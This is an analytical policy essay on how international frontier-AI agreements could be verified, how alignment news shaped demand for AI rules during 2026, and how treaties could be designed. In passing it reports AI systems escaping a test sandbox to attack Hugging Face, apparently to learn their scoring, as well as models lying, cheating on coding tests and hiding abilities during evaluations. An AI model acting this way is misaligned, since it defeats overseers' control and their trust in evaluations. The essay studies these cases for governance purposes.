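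Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a promising start to the two countries' cooperation. China had come late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the Americans were eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in 1994 and ended in 1999, amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. Rivalry has since disrupted other official work on nuclear security, according to NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026 NTI helped to hold an unofficial meeting of experts at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

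The PAL case is ambiguous evidence about treaties. Sharing safety technology can give rival scientists practice in working together, which may help with verification later, but the technology can also make an unrestricted arsenal seem tolerable. The Soviet Union and the United States both built many more warheads after the 1960s, for reasons that had little to do with the locks.

### What an AI inspector would have to see

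An agreement on frontier AI could require checks on computing power, training runs or safety tests, and the methods are at different stages.

| What to check | Main methods | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | Factory and customs records, satellite images, electricity use, site visits | Usable for large known sites, weaker for small or hidden ones |
| How much computing a training run used | Chips or attached devices that keep secure records, with spot checks | Mostly proposals and early prototypes |
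| What a developer trained, and on which data | Repeating random parts of a recorded run, cryptographic proofs | Experiments on small models |
| Whether a developer tested a model as it claims | Auditors with access to the model, sealed test environments | Possible with a willing company, at an early stage between rival states |
| Whether a model that passes is safe | Better evaluations | Unsolved |

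Computing power is the easiest place to start checking an agreement, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips that only a few factories can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellite images or informants without its rival's consent, but it needs that consent to inspect a data centre. It also needs rules about hardware before it can rely on chips that report their location. Such a chip could reply to a coded message from a computer at a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from that computer.

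Counting chips also limits what a cheat could do with any that inspectors miss. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, takes 30,000 chips about three months. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years, so inspectors could miss a stock of that size without much danger. But if the computing needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites, then after four years the same 1,000 chips could match that run's performance in about six weeks. An AI treaty with a fixed threshold would therefore become harder to verify every year. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem to the same degree, since the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink so fast.

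Inspectors who know where a developer's chips are still need a way to check what the chips are used for. During a training run, the developer could save the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in each interval. It would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record when the record was made, so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors could then repeat the training for randomly chosen intervals and compare the results with the records. If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed methods of this kind in 2023 and tried them on small language models. Inspectors would need access to the model, its code and its data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm the training without revealing any of these, but they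 still require far too much computation for frontier models.

Even a perfect check of declared runs would miss an undeclared one. In War on the Rocks, Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to attest to how it had been used without revealing training details. This would help detect undeclared runs only if inspectors knew about all the relevant chips and nobody had tampered with them.

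Tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to verify, because inspectors have to confirm that a developer tested the same model it later released, used methods that bring out its full abilities and reported the results honestly. Brundage (2026), with co-authors from more than two dozen organisations, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. This is a problem even within countries whose governments could order access, and it is worse between rival countries. A model that detects when it is being tested could also produce misleading results for an honest auditor.

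### How ready is "ready enough"?

Some experts are more optimistic than others about verification, largely because they have different tasks in mind. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. This is plausible for a developer that gives auditors access. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, was discussing a rival state when he said on Liron Shapira's podcast *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today.

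*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, is somewhere between the two. It identifies six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. States could eventually combine several, so that a state trying to cheat would have to defeat them all. But many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Bucknall and colleagues call methods for verifying the use of computing hardware "nascent", and they want protection against physical tampering or a fallback such as spot checks of chip shipments.

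If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would catch it. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a state that can silence whistleblowers can probably also keep inspectors out of a building. Even so, a treaty may not need any single method to be highly reliable.

Treaties also differ in how much certainty they need. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that past arms control agreements only partly followed a pattern of stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. It suggests that AI rules based on a system's capabilities are most feasible at a lower level of verification, with more compliance mechanisms rather than more intrusive inspections. This might be enough for reporting duties, but it would be a poor basis for a ban whose members believe that one undetected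 violation could decide who dominates the world.

Daley considers an arrangement more modest than a cap on capabilities, in which the United States and China keep competing but accept limited monitoring, so that each has some warning of what the other is doing. He thinks this is most plausible when neither country can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

More monitoring can also make states less willing to join an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states need enough transparency to catch cheating without making the inspected side vulnerable, and that often no level of transparency achieves both. In the formula above, an inspection can raise both p and the cost of joining. If visits to data centres raise confidence from 70% to 90%, the agreement becomes worth 1.2 points more, but a state that counts the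 loss of secrets as 2 points will be less willing to join. A sealed device that reveals only whether a limit was exceeded could provide much of the same confidence while exposing fewer secrets. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, made a similar compromise by permitting only certified sensors of a set resolution.

Opponents of an AI treaty already cite doubts about verification. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI doesn't fit the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control because it is a general-purpose capability, and that the competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count chips and factories, so an agreement could monitor some of these inputs. Talent and algorithms are harder to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the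 same institute, argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage.

Better verification most directly addresses the fear of cheating. It would only partly address the institute's other claim, that China is behind in several critical areas and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Inspectors could confirm that China kept to a limit, but a limit on the most capable systems would constrain the leading country first. Better verification would also not address Harris's other objection, that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

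### What rivals can safely work on together

A state is unlikely to trust a monitoring device that its rival designed alone, so Bucknall and colleagues see joint development as a way to build confidence in the device. They ask which kinds of technical work rivals could share without helping each other too much. The four dangers they consider are that the work could make AI more capable everywhere, give a rival a particular advantage, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

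Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification mechanisms to be one of the two less challenging areas for cooperation. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used does little to improve the next model. Some risks remain, since designing a device for a particular chip may require knowledge of how that chip works, and a partner could hide a flaw in the tool that lets it fake compliance later. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

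The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for a company's safety framework. These mostly contain knowledge both sides already have. Politics is a bigger problem here than espionage, because governments and companies often use standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure and evaluations are riskier. A joint computing cluster for safety research could also be used to train dangerous systems. Evaluators try to find the limits of what a model can do, and the techniques they discover may also make the model more capable in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' performance on many tasks. Rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content.

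Their assessment covers only risks, leaving benefits for later research, and it rests on reasoning about each area, without data on leaks from past projects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It draws on the PAL case to argue that the United States may want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest, but suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk management protocols and incident reporting. The two works agree about protocols but differ about verification research, which a binding agreement would need more than protocols.

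Alignment research is not one of the four areas. Some of it also makes models more useful, as human feedback did, so a government worried about its lead would have more reason to withhold such work than to withhold a device for counting operations.

Official contacts in late 2026 are at a much earlier stage. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps include no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, so they are not arms control. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together.

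In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws the same advice from nuclear history. He recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. He also warns against always planning for the worst case. The Geneva experts met thirty years before American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. AI developers change their systems too quickly for negotiators to count on having thirty years.

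## Whether alignment progress has reduced calls for AI rules

In the winter of 2025–26, several AI safety researchers said that alignment was going better than they had expected. If such news lowers demand for rules, there should be some sign of this in the following year, such as a minister citing the news as a reason to oppose a treaty. All the evidence here concerns AI, but it comes from a single year in which much else happened.

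### A hopeful winter

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate.

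Garriga-Alonso gave his reasons in the essay *Alignment will happen by default*. Researchers had long feared that a system trained hard to score well would end up pursuing something its developers never wanted. He wrote that as training intensified, models had mostly become better at doing what developers intended. In one experiment, a trading agent built on ChatGPT made an illegal trade, but he argued that the other characters in the scenario had hinted that they wanted it to. He also cited a finding that clear instructions against such behaviour reduced it to nearly zero. In other work, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He expected each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor. He wasn't fully convinced, but thought existing tools would probably be enough.

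Jan Leike, who led alignment work at Anthropic, was more guarded. He titled his post *Alignment is not solved*, but its subtitle adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He recalled worrying about earlier models because OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. Transformer quotes him as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because their models are not yet superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, likewise says that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

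A drop as large as Dalrymple's could reverse a state's decision under the earlier test. If the state would lose 100 points in a catastrophe and 5 points by joining an agreement, then at a 40% risk the agreement would break even by removing one eighth of the risk. At an 8% risk it would have to remove five eighths, and at 5%, all of it. These figures treat extinction as an ordinary large loss. Anyone who thinks it far worse would still want the agreement, and Transformer points out that even a 5% risk could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

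### From optimism to policy

Garriga-Alonso drew a conclusion about what researchers should do, but none about regulation. His list of problems to work on next included animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and how to stop anyone from becoming a permanent dictator. Other people want AI rules because they fear bioterrorism or dictatorship, so a reader could accept his whole essay and still support a treaty.

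*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) comes closer to a policy argument. Will Rinehart wrote it in April for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The article begins with an audience member's worry that competition would make AI companies skimp on testing. Rinehart replies that competition has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

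Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A third model scores the result. Leike said this gave his team its first alignment measure that it could steadily improve on. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress. He is describing Fix A from the earlier example, since nobody forced these companies to adopt the tools.

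Rinehart then cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and learn from them. Wildavsky preferred resilience because each correction makes the next one easier. Rinehart concludes that people who stop searching for safety because the next step might be dangerous give up the knowledge they would need to manage that danger.

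Rinehart argues against a halt, much as Belrose does, and his article never mentions treaties or international rules. Nearly all of it is compatible with a law requiring every developer to run an audit like Petri before releasing a model. Rinehart also gives a reason for such a law when he calls xAI "a different story altogether". xAI competes in the same market as the others, so competition evidently doesn't make every company careful, and binding rules are meant for the companies that are careless.

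Wildavsky's preference for resilience also assumes that people survive their mistakes and can correct them, which is the point in dispute when the feared outcome is extinction or permanent loss of control. A smaller problem is that a company that trains its models to do well on an alignment score may improve the score more than their behaviour. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not continue once models are ten times more capable.

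He had written about Wildavsky before, so he probably favored trial and error before the good news about alignment. He seems to have taken the news as a further argument for a position he already held. This is some evidence that technical progress supplies arguments against restraint, but not that it changed anybody's mind.

Two other researchers think safe AI is possible and conclude that governments have to act. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, said in December that companies would not make AI safe without regulation. He thought their systems needed to be millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Dalrymple's estimate fell roughly sevenfold, which would make little difference to anyone who shares Russell's standard.

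Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. That is almost the same as Dalrymple's figure, but Dalrymple expected a low risk even if alignment research made no progress, whereas Greenblatt expects one only if governments and companies make a large effort. Greenblatt sees the possibility of such a low risk as a reason to seek an agreement.

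### After the breach

People were demanding international rules before anything went badly wrong in 2026. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A new United Nations scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report during a meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel urged guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, harm to children and women, and damage to democratic institutions.

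A few days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test scored the agents. The breach undermined confidence in both alignment and containment, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended and got past the barriers around the test.

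Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The letter carries some weight because its signatories earn their living from the industry they wanted to slow. The breach may have encouraged them to sign, but people who build these systems also see how quickly they improve and could have wanted the same thing anyway.

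The argument reached a much larger public in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post had more than 110 million views and that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, had publicly backed him. Semafor reported that Paul Christiano, who had long believed that AI would advance gradually and that people would make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

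On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, he warned that if spending on safeguards did not rise, AI agents acting together might be able to seize the internet in six to twelve months. He also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, on the same terms as employees. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the essay also called for industry coordination and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and told Fortune that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

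Altman's 10% is not much higher than the 5–8% that had counted as good news in January, though the two men were estimating different things. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, and Altman's figure covered only a few years. A risk of around that size relieved people who had feared 50% but outraged many who had never seen an estimate. Demand for rules after an announcement about safety therefore depends a good deal on what the audience already believed.

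Much of this new demand was for national law, and the employees, for example, addressed Washington. But four days after Amodei's essay, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings required urgent international legal work.

The clearest demand from governments came on 21 September, when the office of Finnish President Alexander Stubb released "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign.

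The Call asks companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review. It asks governments to agree on common standards and to report serious incidents to one another. It also asks the UN to consider creating a body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, check compliance and summon states when AI systems cross certain levels of ability. The signatories pointed to cases in which AI had got past the checks meant to test it, and named the Hugging Face breach. On the same day, the UN's scientific panel said existing safeguards were "unravelling".

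A failed technical fix was among the stated reasons for wanting international rules. This is the best evidence in the record that news about safety affects demand for them, but it covers only bad news. Good news might not reduce demand as much as bad news raises it, because one dramatic failure can alarm people who would never notice a year of slowly improving test scores.

The Call is not binding, and some campaigners wanted more. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the week's speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, but asked every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous development. Countries could do all of this without a treaty. The writer in The Indian Express, by contrast, wanted binding international terms, including advance notice of large training runs. He cited cyberspace as a warning,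 because the UN first convened experts on rules for it in 2004 and the norms they produced are still voluntary.

### The reasons governments gave

Governments had a good opportunity to use the optimistic argument in February 2026, weeks after Dalrymple lowered his estimate. Eighty-eight countries signed the Delhi Declaration at a summit in India. It sets out principles such as transparency and human oversight of important decisions, and creates a shared store of methods for detecting failures. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that disagreement over the wording delayed the text by a day. Negotiators then added a clause that made it voluntary and non-binding, and several reluctant countries, including the United States, signed.

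Trump's science adviser Kratsios, who led the American delegation, argued that technological sovereignty comes from owning infrastructure rather than limiting it. He said the four largest American companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in AI infrastructure that year. His argument did not depend on progress in alignment research.

President Trump gave similar reasons in September. At the UN on 22 September he promised not to stifle AI and compared people who raise concerns about it to those who warn about climate change. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China "by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Tribune notes that he kept calling the wider alarm a "hoax". Somebody who thinks a danger is invented will see little value in an agreement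 against it. But this disbelief doesn't come from any technical fix, so better or worse alignment research would probably not affect it much.

According to The Tribune, India has argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. Chinese officials did not oppose international rules in principle. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Yet China did not sign the Call. The Tribune's writer suspects that Beijing likes to sound responsible while conceding nothing on its own capabilities.

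Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, came closest to relying on a technical fix, though the fix was defensive AI, not alignment. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he said in an interview on 20 November that any AI-based attack came from foreign, mostly Chinese, models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The argument resembles Reagan's case for SDI, because a limit on development would also limit the promised defence. His claim about foreign models is also hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face breach, which an American company's agents carried out.

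Technical safety came up in the US-China dialogue as a subject for cooperation. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) provides only for an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said in a November speech that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Tribune notes that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents without deciding what counts as an incident.

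Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it has no means of verification. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, and the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His position was softer than in September, though he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments had confirmed another session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN, but its outcome is unclear.

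### Rival explanations

Calls for rules were louder at the end of 2026 than at the beginning, so optimism about alignment plainly did not silence them. That doesn't mean it had no effect. The change in demand over the year is a sum of several influences:

change in demand = alignment news + incidents + new capabilities + politics and commerce

Suppose, hypothetically, that support for a treaty rose by 6 percentage points during the year. If incidents and new capabilities had together raised it by 10 points and nothing else mattered, good news about alignment would have lowered it by 4. But the total change for one year isn't enough to separate the effects of incidents, new capabilities, alignment news and other factors.

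New capabilities may explain much of the rise in demand for rules. The post on Windows on Theory described exponential improvement in early 2026, possibly accelerating further as AI began to help develop AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, so demand for rules can grow even while each model is better aligned than the last. The Hugging Face breach showed that alignment and containment had failed, and it also showed how much a large group of agents could do.

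Commercial motives are harder to weigh because they can lead people to support or oppose regulation. The writer in The Indian Express acknowledges that some observers think Amodei and Altman want regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. This might explain why chief executives ask for rules, but it does not explain Coxon well, since he gave up his job. Hundreds of billions of dollars in planned investment also gave the American government a reason to refuse limits, whatever it thought about safety.

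Relations between Washington and Beijing also affected the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the AI talks came under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and a trade truce was due to expire in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to contain the chip dispute. Friendly words about AI safety may have served the same purpose.

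The year was also a weak test because few people heard that alignment was going well. Garriga-Alonso and Leike wrote on blogs that mostly other specialists read, while Coxon's warning had 110 million views. Voters and ministers could hardly become complacent about progress they had never heard of. They might react quite differently if a famous laboratory publicly announced a breakthrough.

The reasons officials gave are better evidence, although officials don't always give their real reasons, as American objections to a nuclear test ban showed. Kratsios and Trump had a motive to mention alignment if they believed in it, because other governments would surely find it easier to accept that American AI is safe than that America is winning and intends to stay ahead. They made the second argument and not the first, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that alignment research had little to do with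 their refusal.

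## Conditions under which technical work and binding rules support each other

Few people outside the field heard the good news about alignment in 2026, so no proposed treaty has yet had to survive a famous laboratory's announcement that it had solved alignment. A treaty would be more likely to survive if its limits loosened as evidence of safety came in, if outsiders judged that evidence, and if every developer had to use the same safeguards. It would also help if those announcing progress described the remaining danger, and if governments prepared inspections before they needed them. The evidence for these conditions is mostly proposals and arguments about AI, because no group of states has tried such an arrangement for frontier AI.

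### Limits that loosen when safety is shown

In the earlier example, Fix A reduced the value of an agreement from 6 points to 3, and the state dropped it because joining still meant giving up 5. Suppose governments instead relaxed the agreement by allowing larger training runs but keeping the inspections. If the relaxed agreement meant giving up only 2 points and still cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%, the state would gain half a point by staying in.

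The most detailed proposal for a halt only partly works this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, the draft limits the computing used to train it.

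| Computing operations in a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models and researching particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. But members would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring. Countries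 that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and as a last resort members could use military force against a project to build superintelligence.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council could permit safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe, even above the upper limit. It could also test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new ones.

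So the draft has a procedure for loosening the limits, but none of its articles says what evidence would justify doing so. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt in their discussion of the draft, and leave the details open:

- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field
- experts have reached an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
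- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project is in place and proceeds with due caution

World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and instability between countries.

These conditions define when the halt would end but set no steps toward that point. A method that reliably aligned models slightly more capable than today's would meet none of them, and a government would have more reason to leave the halt as several such methods succeeded. Carlsmith's version handles partial progress better because it applies a standard again at each new level of capability. A schedule could combine the two. Developers could train models three times as large if researchers correctly predicted how models at the current limit would behave, and the limit would drop back if a prediction failed.

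### Letting outsiders judge

A developer that wants to train its next model should not be the one to decide whether the safety evidence is good enough. Other industries with dangerous products use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. Covering development matters because a system can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

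A developer that wanted permission for a larger training run might build its case like this:

1. It states a precise claim, for example that the new model will not escape from its data centre and cause a catastrophe.
2. It divides the claim into parts. The model will probably lack the skills to escape, the barriers would hold if it had them, and staff would notice an attempt in time to shut the model down.
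3. It gives evidence for each part, such as tests of smaller models, attacks on the barriers by hired experts, and shutdown drills.
4. It lists its assumptions, such as that the model does not hide its abilities during tests.
5. Outside reviewers look for gaps and approve or refuse the run. If a later drill fails, the approval lapses.

This structure lets reviewers see how much the conclusion depends on each claim. If the conclusion needs four claims to be true and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 81% sure of the conclusion, assuming their doubts are independent. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, they would have to be about 99.75% sure of each claim.

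AI companies have mostly judged their own safety evidence. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company plans from 2025, Google DeepMind sent these judgments to its own safety councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison, found that three companies had set conditions for halting development and intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators goes further, but even an evaluator with full access may lack the power to withhold approval.

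Carlsmith thinks a government regulator could have that power within one country. Companies would show their trade secrets to officials who aren't competitors, while continuing to compete with each other. He is much less hopeful about rival countries. If an international body employed Chinese reviewers, the American government would assume anything it submitted would reach Beijing, where it could help a secret project and shorten how long a pause could last. Governments could respond by sharing everything or by never approving new systems. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checking and more neutral evaluators as possible compromises, but has no worked-out solution.

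The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used in his race model, prefers that developers share their methods. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. Its scenario for the delay, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would publish their training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Experts in any country could then check a developer's reasoning, and reviewers would have fewer secrets to leak.

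The leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms. This loss is acceptable under the plan, which aims for several companies in several countries to reach similar levels. A hidden project could also use whatever the others published, though publication would make it harder for a declared project to hide dangerous practices.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A developer with billions of dollars at stake will look for the easiest way to pass a safety test. If an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, a developer that trains five unsafe versions and submits whichever passes has a 67% chance of getting one through, assuming the results are independent. The rules should therefore make developers register every version before the test and report every failure. Reviewers would also have to keep some tests secret and change them often, because a developer that knows a test can train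 a model to do well on it.

Opponents of development could make the opposite mistake and demand evidence that nobody can supply. An "established consensus" among experts has no numerical threshold, so a few prominent dissenters might be enough to keep the halt in place. Even a numerical standard can be impossible to meet. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and nobody can safely run thousands of trials of a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

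Any standard short of proof depends on judging how well smaller models predict larger ones. Governments can at least agree on that standard before they know who will pass it. They should also say how much risk they will accept because, as Carlsmith argues, waiting has dangers too.

### The same safeguards for everyone

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that relates its safety practices to California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company said some of its internal practices went beyond the law. Competitors are free to skip those practices, so a careful laboratory could fall behind a reckless one. If the law required them of every laboratory, none would fall behind by adopting them.

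A national law can do this only among the developers it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A modest audit requirement could begin with a few countries, but a long halt would need nearly every country to take part.

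Equal rules also burden some countries more than others, since a cap on training constrains the leader first. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, so the United States, whose signature matters most, would have the strongest commercial reason to refuse. Promising AI chips to members would do little to persuade it, because American companies already design most of those chips. A requirement to use the same safeguards would constrain the leader less than a cap on training, so it would be easier to negotiate but would also slow AI development less.

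### Saying what a fix leaves out

People can misread an accurate announcement if it covers only one danger. Suppose a total risk of 10% consists of 6 percentage points from AI that escapes control, 2 from criminals or terrorists who misuse it, and 2 from a small group that uses it to seize power. An alignment method that removes 5 of the first 6 points would nearly solve the control problem, but half the total risk would remain. The remaining risk could be larger, because a system that reliably obeys is more useful to someone who wants to seize power. If the method doubled the risk of such a seizure, 7 points would remain.

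When laboratories announce progress on a safety method, they could attach a standard summary of which systems they tested, how often the method still failed, whether they expect it to work on more capable systems, and which dangers it does not address. The climate experiments that used balanced texts offer some support for this proposal.

Companies have little reason to draw attention to the danger that remains, and reporters may leave it out, as they did with denaturing in 1946. Regulators could require a summary of that danger in a safety case, but they couldn't make a newspaper print it. Too many warnings might also lead readers to ignore them all.

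A treaty's text can be just as one-sided. The preamble to the draft by Scher and colleagues justifies a halt by the danger that superintelligence would kill everyone. If governments came to believe that researchers had solved alignment, they could decide that this reason no longer applied, which is what Dai feared. Yet Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want at least several more years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentration of power. Adding those dangers to the preamble would make the treaty harder to dismiss after a breakthrough, but probably also harder to sign, because governments disagree about how much power is too much and who should hold it.

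### Building the brakes

Carlsmith uses the phrase "building the brakes" for preparing to restrain AI development, so that governments can do so if stronger evidence shows they need to. Someone optimistic about alignment can support this because it doesn't commit anyone to stopping.

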